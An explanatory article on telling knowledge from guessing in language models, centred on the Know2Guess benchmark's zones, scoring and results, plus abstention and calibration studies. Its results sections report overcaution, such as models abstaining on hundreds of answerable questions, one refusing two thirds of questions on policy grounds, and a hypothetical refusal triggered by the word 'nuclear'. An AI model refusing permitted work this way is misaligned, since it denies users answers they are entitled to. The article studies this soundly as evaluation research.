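# Telling knowledge from guessing in language models, and labelling test questions for contamination risk

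## What separates a known answer from a guess?

Knowledge-boundary evaluation tests where a language model's information ends and what the model does beyond that point. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people use it to answer questions, among other things. Testers give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with agreed answers, and usually report the share it got right. That share does not show how the model reached its correct answers or why it left some questions unanswered.

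One of the 1,200 questions in the benchmark *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor. A model could arrive at the correct answer, Chicago, in any of three ways. It may have retained the fact because many texts in its training data described the reactor. It may have guessed correctly from only two facts, that Fermi worked in America and that Chicago is a large American city with a well-known university. Or its training data may have contained this very question and its answer, since Meng and colleagues took the question from an older public collection.

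A non-answer can also have different causes. A model may decline because it lacks the information, because the question does not determine an answer, or because a safety rule forbids the reply. For example, a model with an overly broad rule about weapons might refuse the Fermi question because it contains the word "nuclear", even though it could have answered "Chicago".

### The four measures and their terms

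Here, a *known answer* is a correct answer that the model gives reliably, above chance and across rewordings of the question, because it has the information. A *guess* is an answer the model gives without enough information to support it, even if the answer is correct.

Answerability belongs to the question. An *answerable question* has a determinate answer that the available information supports: which dissolved gas do fish take in through their gills? (Oxygen.)

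*Abstention* means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or nobody could determine it. One Know2Guess item describes an undated catalogue that credits two editors for a work called "Indigo Beacon" and asks who the lead editor was. The item doesn't identify the lead editor, so the question should not get an answer, and abstaining is *productive abstention*. Abstaining on the fish question is *unnecessary abstention*.

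A *policy refusal* is when a model declines to answer because of a safety or policy rule, whether or not it knows the answer. For example, "How do I make the nerve agent sarin at home?" has a definite answer, but we can't tell from a refusal whether the model could give it.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and the Fermi question is plausibly contaminated. The data must include the test item or its answer key. An encyclopedia article that places the reactor in Chicago does not count, because models gain knowledge from such articles. *Exposure* means that a particular model was trained on a particular test question. Outsiders can seldom confirm exposure, so they use substitutes. A *contamination-risk label* is a field in the question's record showing how likely models are to have seen it. A *detector* is a statistical test for inferring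 exposure from a model's behaviour or token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to each next piece of text), without access to the training data.

*Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model attempts. A model that abstains on 20 questions out of 100 and refuses 5 has a coverage of 75 percent.

Crossing the two kinds of question with the three kinds of response gives six cases:

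| | Model answers | Model abstains | Model refuses on policy grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Right if the answer is correct, otherwise wrong | Wrong: unnecessary abstention | Wrong, unless a rule really covers the question |
| **Unanswerable question** | Wrong, whatever the answer | Right: productive abstention | Wrong, unless a rule really covers the question |

The left-hand column includes two different failures, which Wagner (2026) treats separately throughout *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*. A model can give a wrong answer to a good question, or it can answer a question that it should have declined to answer. More training on facts might fix the first failure without affecting the second.

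The word "unnecessary" can be slightly misleading, because it describes the question, not what the model has learned. If a model never learned the fact about Fermi's reactor, abstaining is more useful than making up an answer, yet both count as errors. A rate of unnecessary abstention therefore mixes excess caution with real ignorance.

### What accuracy leaves out

Meng and colleagues tested two open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) on answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B had similar accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) on the answerable questions, at 41 and 44 percent. But Llama abstained on 11 percent of the unanswerable questions, while Mistral abstained on 94 percent.

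These are small models, but the strongest ones also show a gap between accuracy and good judgement. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that ranks models, runs a factual-recall benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, an undated results page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this index with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but an index of 46. If the 2025 definitions still hold, Fable 5.1 answers about 22 percent of questions wrongly, which is the difference between its accuracy and its index.

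Plain accuracy scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so it doesn't penalize guessing or show how often a model abstains. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring methods on 31 models, including GPT-5.2, notes that counting right answers cannot distinguish luck from understanding and gives no credit for partial knowledge. When the researchers let models abstain from multiple-choice questions and deducted points for errors, the strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while the older open-weight model Command-R+ often did.

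### The correction for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, pure luck has a calculable size, and examiners of human students worked out long ago how to subtract it. Suppose each question has m options and a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions. On the remaining 1 − k it picks at random and hits the right option once in m tries. Its accuracy p is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives the estimated known share:

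k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With five options and an accuracy of 60 percent, k is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 50 percent. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 50, guesses at the other 50 and gets 10 of those right, for a total of 60. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 2025), a teaching module that dates from 1988, subtracts the number wrong, divided by m − 1, from the number right, which here gives 60 − 40/4, again 50. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, often without naming it. For example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

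This all assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks blindly among all the options, which is false when the test-taker has partial knowledge. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption "usually totally implausible", though he defended the scoring method on a different one. Frary imagines a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three, the student can expect 5 right and 10 wrong. The corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔, which credits the student with almost two known answers when there are none.

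Misinformation, by contrast, lowers the estimate. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will choose the same wrong option every time and can fall below chance; an accuracy of 10 percent on five options gives a "known share" of minus 12.5 percent. The correction also removes only the average effect of luck. On 40 four-option questions, a student who guesses every answer can expect 10 right and a corrected score of 0, but 13 lucky hits would give a score of 4. For these reasons, Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. It seems best to treat k as a rough adjustment to a whole test, because it can't be used to tell which answers were known.

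*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reveals partial knowledge in models by pooling the options of several questions, for instance five questions with four options each, and having the model choose every answer from the pool of 20. The chance of guessing a question correctly drops from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that recognises the right answer should still pick it, provided no other option in the pool also fits, but one that used to find it by ruling out three implausible options may now choose an answer that belongs to another question. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy "elimination credit".

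Open questions have no answer options, so there is no 1/m to subtract, but a guess can still do far better than a random word. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that continues with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. That shortcut would work for most people with such names, so it would look like knowledge on most tests.

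Testers can estimate how much luck and prior learning contribute to a score by withholding the evidence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six frontier models (the most capable at the time) were asked questions about a collection of documents without seeing it, and told to guess. Random guessing on the yes/no and other two-way questions would correctly answer about 3 percent of the whole test. The models got more than half of those two-way questions right, which the researchers take as a sign that training had supplied some of the answers. That is plausible, but models with no knowledge could also get more than half right if they favour "yes" and "yes" is more often the correct answer. Either way, the comparison applies to a batch of questions and can't show which individual answers came from knowledge.

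### Knowing as dependable answering

Philosophers tend to agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but they agree less about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions of knowledge. One excludes guesses because they are not beliefs, which have to fit with the believer's other beliefs. Another excludes them because nothing justifies them. Neither condition is easy to check in a language model, so most researchers use an observable criterion instead. They count a model as knowing a fact if it keeps getting the fact right when the tester changes things that should not matter.

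An obvious test is to reword the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this with 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, and found poor consistency in every model they tried.

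Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned the idea into a precise rule and applied it to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote four questions about each, with two wordings in each of two directions. For example, "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" test the same fact in opposite directions. Each model answered each question eight times. Under this rule, a model knows a fact if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are right.

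A separate test gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and counted the fact as stored if the model supplied the name. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Yet they failed the four-question rule on 26 to 34 percent of the facts when they had to answer at once, and on 11 to 12 percent when they could first generate intermediate reasoning. So an answer, right or wrong, does not prove whether the model knows the fact.

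Rewording made no significant difference in any of the 104 statistical tests that Calderon and colleagues ran, a marked change from the results of 2021. The tests compared overall performance under two wordings, so rewording may still have changed the results for individual facts. The order of the question did matter, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 percent when the question reversed it. The reversed questions were no harder when they came with multiple-choice options. Whether a model "knows" a fact that it can recognise but not produce depends on the definition, and under the one used here it does not.

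A single right answer can't show whether a model knew the answer or guessed it. Suppose again that a question has five options and that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. It is certain to be right if it knows and has a one in five chance if it guesses, so a right answer multiplies the odds that it knew by five. The probability that a right answer reflects knowledge is then 83 percent if the model knows half the material, but only 36 percent if it knows a tenth. Repeating the question helps a great deal. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of ten right answers in ten random picks on a five-option question at 0.0000001.

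That tiny number applies only if the guesses are independent of one another, and a model's guesses often are not. If it favours "Sweden" for a Swedish-sounding name, it will favour it all ten times. Repeated sampling detects random guessing, and rewording detects answers that depend on how the question is phrased, but a good shortcut can pass both tests. A model that memorised the Fermi question with its answer can also pass both, because it may well answer "Chicago" under any wording.

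### Calibration, calibration error and AUROC

Much of the research on guessing uses a confidence score, either a percentage that the model outputs as text or a number that researchers compute from its token probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely these scores match the share of answers that are right. For example, a model is well calibrated at 80 percent confidence if 80 out of 100 answers with that score are right.

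*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses this into one number, where zero is perfect. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives five answers with 90 percent confidence and five with 50 percent. If three of the first five are right, the gap is 30 points, and if two of the second five are right, the gap is 10 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the simple average of the two gaps, 20 points or 0.20.

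A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not help pick out guesses. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two such groups. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where "positive" means whichever group the tester wants to pick out; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all but the pair 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half.

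AUROC does not depend on the absolute level of confidence. A model that gives 99 percent confidence to all its right answers and 95 percent to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.47.

Anyone reporting an AUROC should also name the two groups it compares, because the same score can separate one pair of groups well and another badly. Wagner tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on at most 300 questions each. Classifiers that he trained on the models' output confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. The same confidence features separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

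## How can one test record all four measures at once?

Meng and colleagues designed Know2Guess so that a single run of a model over the benchmark produces data on answerability, abstention, refusal and contamination risk. They label each question for answerability and contamination risk before any model takes the test. A small program called a parser then sorts the model's output into categories to identify abstentions and refusals. Combining the labels with the parser's results shows, for example, how often a model abstained on answerable questions with a high contamination risk.

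### The question record

The record has six main parts, which Meng and colleagues write as x = (q, G, z, e, o, r). The table shows these parts for the questions about Fermi's reactor and the work called "Indigo Beacon".

| Part | Meaning | Fermi's reactor | "Indigo Beacon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | The question | Where did Fermi build the first nuclear reactor? | Who was the lead editor? |
| G | Accepted answers and grading rule | Chicago, plus any accepted variants | No accepted answer |
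| z | Zone | A, B or C | D |
| e | Whether the model should abstain | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |
| o | Origin | Real public question | Synthetic question |
| r | Contamination-risk tag | Low, medium or high | Low |

Further fields give the subject area, the question type, the source, a reference date and any changes to the original wording.

The risk tag is a rough estimate based on clues such as how well known the subject is. Of the 867 answerable questions, 531 are tagged high, 142 medium and 194 low. Each question has the same tag for every model, even though the models had different training data, so the tag can't establish a particular model's exposure. Unanswerable questions are all tagged low, but only for bookkeeping, and Meng and colleagues leave them out when they compare risk groups.

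### Zones A to D

The 960 answerable questions come from five public datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), TriviaQA (general trivia), MedMCQA (medicine), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and SciQ (science). Zone A has 420 questions on relatively well-known subjects, and zone B has 300 on less well-known ones. Zone C has 240 questions that Meng and colleagues altered without changing the answer, for instance by adding a distracting candidate answer or rearranging the task. The Fermi question could be turned into a zone C question by first stating that Fermi also worked in New York.

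The zones are not lettered in order of difficulty. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B answered 29 percent of the zone B questions correctly and 47 percent of the zone C questions.

Zone D contains the 240 unanswerable questions, 48 for each subject area. A program generated them from templates in three ways:

- *Invented entities* (96 questions). The template contains a made-up name for a person, institution, work or event. An illustration would be "In which year did the Quellmarsh Observatory open?", because there is no such observatory.
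- *Unsupported combinations* (84 questions). The parts sound familiar, but no source supports the link between them. A question in this style would be "Which comet did Enrico Fermi discover from Chicago?" Fermi discovered no comet.
- *Missing information* (60 questions). The question leaves out something that the reader would need to choose one answer. The "Indigo Beacon" question belongs here.

A careful reader can spot missing information from the question alone, without knowing the subject. With an invented observatory, the model has to recognise that it has no information about something that sounds plausible. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences can also rank most Zone D questions above the answerable ones, so a model might abstain because it picks up on the same cues.

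Meng and colleagues set aside 120 development questions to settle the prompts, the parser and the grading rules. The other 1,080 form the test: 377 from zone A, 272 from B, 218 from C and 213 from D. They kept each family of zone D templates entirely within one set, so the test contains no close variants of the zone D questions used for tuning.

### From a model's output to one of four states

The standard prompt asks the model for a decision, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a final answer. Suppose that for the Fermi question a model outputs the decision ANSWER, a confidence of 90 and the final answer "Chicago." with a full stop. The strict parser, which produces the main results, handles this in five steps:

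1. It looks for the decision and accepts only ANSWER, ABSTAIN_DONT_KNOW or REFUSE_POLICY. Here it finds ANSWER.
2. It reads the confidence as a whole number, 90. It would reduce 150 to 100, and it would enter 50 if the output contained no number.
3. It takes the text of the final answer. If the model left that field out, the parser would use the last line of ordinary content.
4. It changes the text to lower case, tidies the spacing and removes punctuation and quotation marks from both ends, which gives "chicago".
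5. It compares the result with the accepted answers and finds a match, so the answer is correct.

The comparison is literal and the parser keeps articles and punctuation in the answer, so "the University of Chicago" would count as wrong unless the record listed it as an accepted variant. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be correct.

An ABSTAIN_DONT_KNOW decision would have counted as unnecessary abstention on the Fermi question and as productive abstention on the "Indigo Beacon" question. REFUSE_POLICY gets no credit on either question. The fourth state, PARSE_ERROR, is for empty outputs and also gets no credit.

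Suppose the model responds to the "Indigo Beacon" question with "I don't know who the lead editor was" and leaves out the decision. The strict parser gives credit for abstention only when the model chooses it explicitly, so it treats any untagged text as an attempted answer. The attempt is wrong because zone D has no accepted answers. This seems harsh on a sensible reply, but if untagged text counted as abstention, a model that ignored the instructions and produced rambling or broken text would get full marks on zone D.

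Meng and colleagues also used a more lenient parser to check how much this strictness affected the scores. It accepts small variations in formatting and searches untagged text for a fixed list of phrases, first those that suggest a refusal and then those that suggest abstention. Eight of the nine models had identical reliability scores under both parsers. FLAN-T5-Large's score rose from 0.083 to 0.129 under the lenient parser, a gain of 49 questions. So few models seem to have lost credit under the strict rule for abstaining in plain words, at least in words that were on the list.

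### The reliability score and its companions

The main score, reliability, is the share of all N questions on which the model did the right thing:

Rel = (1/N) × Σ [ 1(e = 0, state is ANSWER, answer is in G) + 1(e = 1, state is ABSTAIN_DONT_KNOW) ]

The sum runs over all the questions, and 1(…) equals 1 if every condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Qwen3.5-9B answered 419 of the 867 answerable questions correctly and abstained on 197 of the 213 unanswerable ones. Its reliability is (419 + 197)/1,080, or 0.5704.

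The other outcomes for this model were 399 wrong answers and 49 abstentions on answerable questions, and 16 answers to unanswerable ones. These counts are enough to work out the companion metrics:

| Metric | Calculation for Qwen3.5-9B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 419/867 | 48.3% |
| Productive abstention | 197/213 | 92.5% |
| Unnecessary abstention | 49/867 | 5.7% |
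| Coverage | (419 + 399 + 16)/1,080 | 77.2% |
| Accuracy when answering | 419/834 | 50.2% |
| Wrong answers when answering | 415/834 | 49.8% |

Meng and colleagues call the last of these the hallucination rate. They also report refusals, parse errors, expected calibration error and "boundary sharpness", which is reliability in zone D minus reliability in zone C. Qwen3.5-9B's boundary sharpness is 0.925 − 0.404 = 0.521. A model can get a large value by judging well when to abstain, but a model that always abstained would score 1, the highest possible value.

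The reliability score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Unanswerable questions make up about 20 percent of the test, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on answerable questions adds about four times as much to the score as the same gain in productive abstention. A program that abstained on every question would score 213/1,080, or 0.197, and three of the nine models scored lower.

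Know2Guess measures whether a model attempts questions that have no supported answer. Despite the benchmark's name, its score can't separate known answers from guesses, because each model produces only one output per question under a given prompt, always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

### How nine models behaved

All nine models are open-weight and range from 0.25 to 24 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues tested no frontier systems, gave the models no search tools, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning mode of the two newest Qwen models. The table shows the results under the standard prompt.

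| Model | Reliability | Accuracy on answerable questions | Productive abstention | Unnecessary abstention | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.570 | 48% | 92% | 6% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.540 | 44% | 94% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.472 | 34% | 100% | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.381 | 28% | 81% | 33% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.355 | 41% | 11% | 0.1% | 34% |
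| FLAN-T5-Base | 0.238 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 0.161 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.157 | 8% | 46% | 12% | 48% |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 0.083 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B have the most balanced profiles. They abstained on more than nine in ten unanswerable questions and on only about one in twenty answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B leads by 33 questions, but the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two scores overlap (0.541 to 0.600 and 0.510 to 0.569), so the order of the top two is uncertain. About half of the answers both models gave were wrong.

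Qwen3-8B abstained on every question in zone D, but it also abstained on 312 of the 867 answerable questions, so zone D alone makes its judgement look better than it is. When Qwen3-8B abstained, the question was unanswerable only 41 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Despite its extra caution, Qwen3-8B was barely more accurate on the answerable questions it attempted, getting 54 percent right compared with 51 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. This comparison is rough because the two models may not have learned the same facts.

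Llama-3-8B hardly ever abstained. It did so on one answerable question and 24 unanswerable ones, 21 of which had missing information. It never abstained on the 75 unsupported combinations. Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral-Small and Qwen3-8B abstained on every question with missing information. Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-Small made all their zone D mistakes on invented entities and unsupported combinations. These results fit the idea that questions with missing information are the easiest of the three unanswerable types to spot.

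The FLAN-T5 models, which are older and smaller, never abstained and may not have followed the output format at all. Their calibration errors equal, to four decimal places, the gap between 50 percent and their accuracy when answering, as would happen if they never gave a confidence and the parser entered 50 every time. FLAN-T5-Base's calibration error of 0.26, the lowest of all nine models, therefore appears to come from the parser's default value. Among the models that did give a confidence, the errors run from 0.42 to 0.57. Qwen3.5-9B had an error of 0.48 and an accuracy of 50 percent, so its average stated confidence must have been about 98 percent if it was overconfident throughout.

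Qwen2.5-1.5B has low scores for a different reason, as it output a policy refusal on two thirds of the questions.

Medicine was hard for every model, with no reliability score above 0.25. Zone D supplies about a fifth of the questions in each subject area, so a model could score about 0.2 by abstaining on those and answering no other question correctly. Matching answers literally may partly explain the low scores, because medical terms often have several accepted forms.

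### The effect of the prompt

Meng and colleagues gave three of the models the same 1,080 questions under three further prompts. In one, they asked only for an answer and gave no option to abstain. In the other two, a compact prompt and one with many separators between its parts, they kept the option and changed only the wording and layout.

| Model | Measure | Standard prompt | Compact prompt | Prompt with many separators |
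|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Productive abstention | 11% | 73% | 28% |
| | Accuracy on answerable questions | 41% | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Productive abstention | 81% | 47% | 69% |
| | Accuracy on answerable questions | 28% | 36% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Productive abstention | 46% | 0% | 94% |
| | Accuracy on answerable questions | 8% | 4% | 2% |

With the compact prompt, Llama-3-8B abstained on 155 unanswerable questions, up from 24 with the standard prompt. It lost 34 right answers on answerable questions, and its unnecessary abstentions rose from 1 to 52. Its reliability increased from 0.355 to 0.444. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so its stored information can't explain the difference. Llama-3-8B was able to abstain on most unanswerable questions when the instructions changed, although its results under the standard prompt make it seem unable to recognise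 them.

The compact prompt's effect on abstention varies by model. It made both Qwen2.5 models abstain less and reduced the smaller one's productive abstention to zero. The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B beats Llama-3-8B by 0.381 to 0.355 under the standard prompt, but Llama-3-8B leads by 0.444 to 0.384 under the compact prompt.

A large change in Qwen2.5-3B doesn't show up in its reliability score, which was almost the same under the standard and compact prompts. The difference was three questions, which could easily be chance. But with the compact prompt, the model answered 74 more answerable questions correctly and abstained on 71 fewer unanswerable ones.

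The answers also depend on the prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 41 to 35 percent when the prompt no longer offered the option to abstain, even though the model had abstained on only one answerable question under the standard prompt. The parser may account for part of the drop, because in this condition it takes the first line of the output as the answer, and a model may begin with something else.

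An abstention rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and the quality of a comparison between models depends on the choice of prompt. Models do still differ when given the same prompt. But the statement "Llama-3-8B abstains on 11 percent of unanswerable questions" is incomplete without the prompt, which can change the figure by 60 percentage points.

### The April and August versions

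Meng and colleagues released their first version on 30 April 2026 and named Qwen2.5-3B the most reliable model in its abstract. In the August 2026 version, Qwen2.5-3B ranks fourth, behind Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral-Small, which they had added to the original list of FLAN-T5, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models. Qwen2.5-3B still ranks first among the models in both versions, and its reliability changed only from 0.366 to 0.381.

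The behaviour behind these scores changed far more:

| Model | Reliability, April → August | Productive abstention, April → August | Accuracy on answerable questions, April → August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.366 → 0.381 | 92% → 81% | 23% → 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.341 → 0.355 | 81% → 11% | 22% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.279 → 0.157 | 99% → 46% | 10% → 8% |

Llama-3-8B has nearly the same reliability in both versions, but in April it looked cautious and in August it looked as if it would answer almost anything. (Its April figures also contain a small inconsistency: its results on answerable and unanswerable questions imply a reliability of 0.334, not 0.341.)

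Both versions have 1,200 questions in five subject areas, and both test sets have 867 answerable and 213 unanswerable questions, with the same number of low-risk tags. These matching totals do not prove that the questions are identical. In August, Meng and colleagues stressed that no zone D question has a hidden answer and that the invented-entity questions are not small edits of public ones, which may mean that they rewrote part of the zone. New questions, a new prompt or a different parser could each have caused a large fall in productive abstention, and the published totals don't show which did.

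The conclusion about prompts also changed. In April, Llama-3-8B's reliability varied by only 0.012 across three paraphrases of the prompt, and Meng and colleagues reported that rewording the prompt did not change the main ranking. In August, the model's reliability varied by 0.090 across the three prompts that allowed abstention. Very similar paraphrases may be a weak test of how much wording matters. Anyone citing a Know2Guess result should therefore give both the version and the prompt.

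### Prompts and abstention in other tests

Other researchers have found that wording has equally large effects, including on larger models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 saved versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answerable factual questions. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75 percent. On average, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. When Moon added one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91 percent.

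A model that based its abstentions on its chance of being right should have abstained more often when Moon raised the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent. With the extra line, the abstention rate instead fell by 0.8 percentage points. So these models responded strongly to being offered the words "I abstain" but hardly at all to the condition for using them. When the prompt forbade abstention, they answered between 35 and 61 percent of the questions correctly, which suggests that they had often abstained on questions they could have answered.

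*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the reverse problem with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. With a prompt that had worked for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the required confidence reached 80 percent. The paper then tested 20 paraphrases of the prompt, each with a required confidence of 100 percent, and 13 of them produced abstention on more than 80 percent of the questions. The main experiment used a paraphrase that had produced abstention every time. That was reasonable for studying how abstention works, but it means that the model's willingness to abstain was partly a result of the choice of prompt.

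GPT-4o is sensitive to prompt wording too. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it abstained on 72 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when the prompt included cautionary wording, and on 35 percent when it didn't.

The text before a question can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports on models that received a claim and then evidence that neither supported nor contradicted it. When the claim was presented as the assistant's own confident earlier statement, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 32 percentage points compared with no hint. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41 points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and by 21 points for Qwen3.5, while Gemma's barely changed. The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim,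 so the increase may reflect that request as much as the pressure.

None of these experiments covers the newest frontier systems. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, both with the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so that the model should abstain. Because the versions differ in only one option, a model can't tell them apart by the question's wording, as it might be able to in zone D of Know2Guess.

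When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 percent of the questions, the two Gemini models on about 6 percent, the three Claude models on 36 to 49 percent and OpenAI's Astra on 63 percent. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at 11 points each. So even among frontier systems, the general tendency to abstain varied far more than the effect of removing the right answer.

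Astra's high abstention rate is not necessarily a fault, because the questions concern narrow research findings that a model may well not have learned. Astra was also the most accurate of the eight models when it did answer, and it had the highest overall score, 0.541, which counts both right answers and appropriate abstentions. But half of the questions had no right option, so a program that always abstained would have scored about 0.5.

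## Are the unanswerable questions really unanswerable?

Know2Guess gives credit for an abstention only when the question is labelled as one the model should decline. Other abstention tests do the same, so a wrong label can cause a correct answer to be scored as an error. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions a model should decline into six types. The table adds a seventh, invented entities, which appear in zone D of Know2Guess.

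| Type | Example | Why it has no answer | For whom, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has settled or discovered it | Everyone, until somebody does |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Mark Twain wrote it | Everyone, unless the premise later comes true |
| Missing context | How many bolts in total does it take? | The text leaves out the quantities | Everyone who sees only this text |
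| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | "We" could be any American college team | Everyone but the person asking |
| Outdated fact | What score do viewers give the latest season of a running series? | The answer changed after the model's training data ended | Only models with older data and no search tool |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | It depends on taste | Everyone, though a reasoned opinion may be a good reply |
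| Invented entity | In which year did the Quellmarsh Observatory open? | There is no such observatory | Everyone, as long as the name belongs to nothing real |

Some of these labels can become wrong over time. For example, AbstentionBench includes a false-premise question about when *Game of Thrones* is coming to Netflix, which would become answerable if Netflix licensed the show.

Labels for outdated facts become wrong soonest. Kirichenko and colleagues took theirs from FreshQA, a list of questions with regularly updated answers. They compared the versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024 and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed. They chose the dates so that the second fell after every tested model's training data ended. A model trained on text from 2025 may well have learned the December answers, and should give them rather than decline to answer.

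A model can sometimes answer correctly even when its training data is older than the question's source. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions written from pages that appeared after a knowledge cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose published cut-off precedes all of these pages, still had an accuracy of 19.8 percent without search. Some of its correct answers were probably good guesses, and others may have followed from older information. Across the models, 32.4 percent of the responses without search denied the question's premise. This mistake is understandable, because a model has no record of either an event that happened after its training or one that never happened.

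Correcting a false premise or asking a clarifying question, such as which team the user means, is often a better response to an unanswerable question than silence. AbstentionBench counts both as abstention, along with answers that carry enough caveats, so its definition is much broader than the explicit decision that Know2Guess requires.

The answer format can also change whether a question is answerable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) points out that a multiple-choice question with the option "I don't know" is always formally answerable, because that option can be the correct choice. *Abstain-R1* removed the option from an existing test before using it.

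### AbstentionBench: 20 datasets and 20 models

Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets from the research literature and kept 17. They added altered versions of three popular mathematics and science tests (GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU), for a total of 20. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions, with at most 3,500 from any one dataset. Some of the questions are answerable, although a caption in the paper describes them all as unanswerable. In a sample of 8,220 questions that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) drew from the benchmark, 45 percent were unanswerable.

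For the three altered tests, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable questions by deleting context:

1. They used a search pattern to find problems that give some information before the final question.
2. They kept the original as an answerable question and made a copy.
3. They deleted everything in the copy up to the start of the final question.

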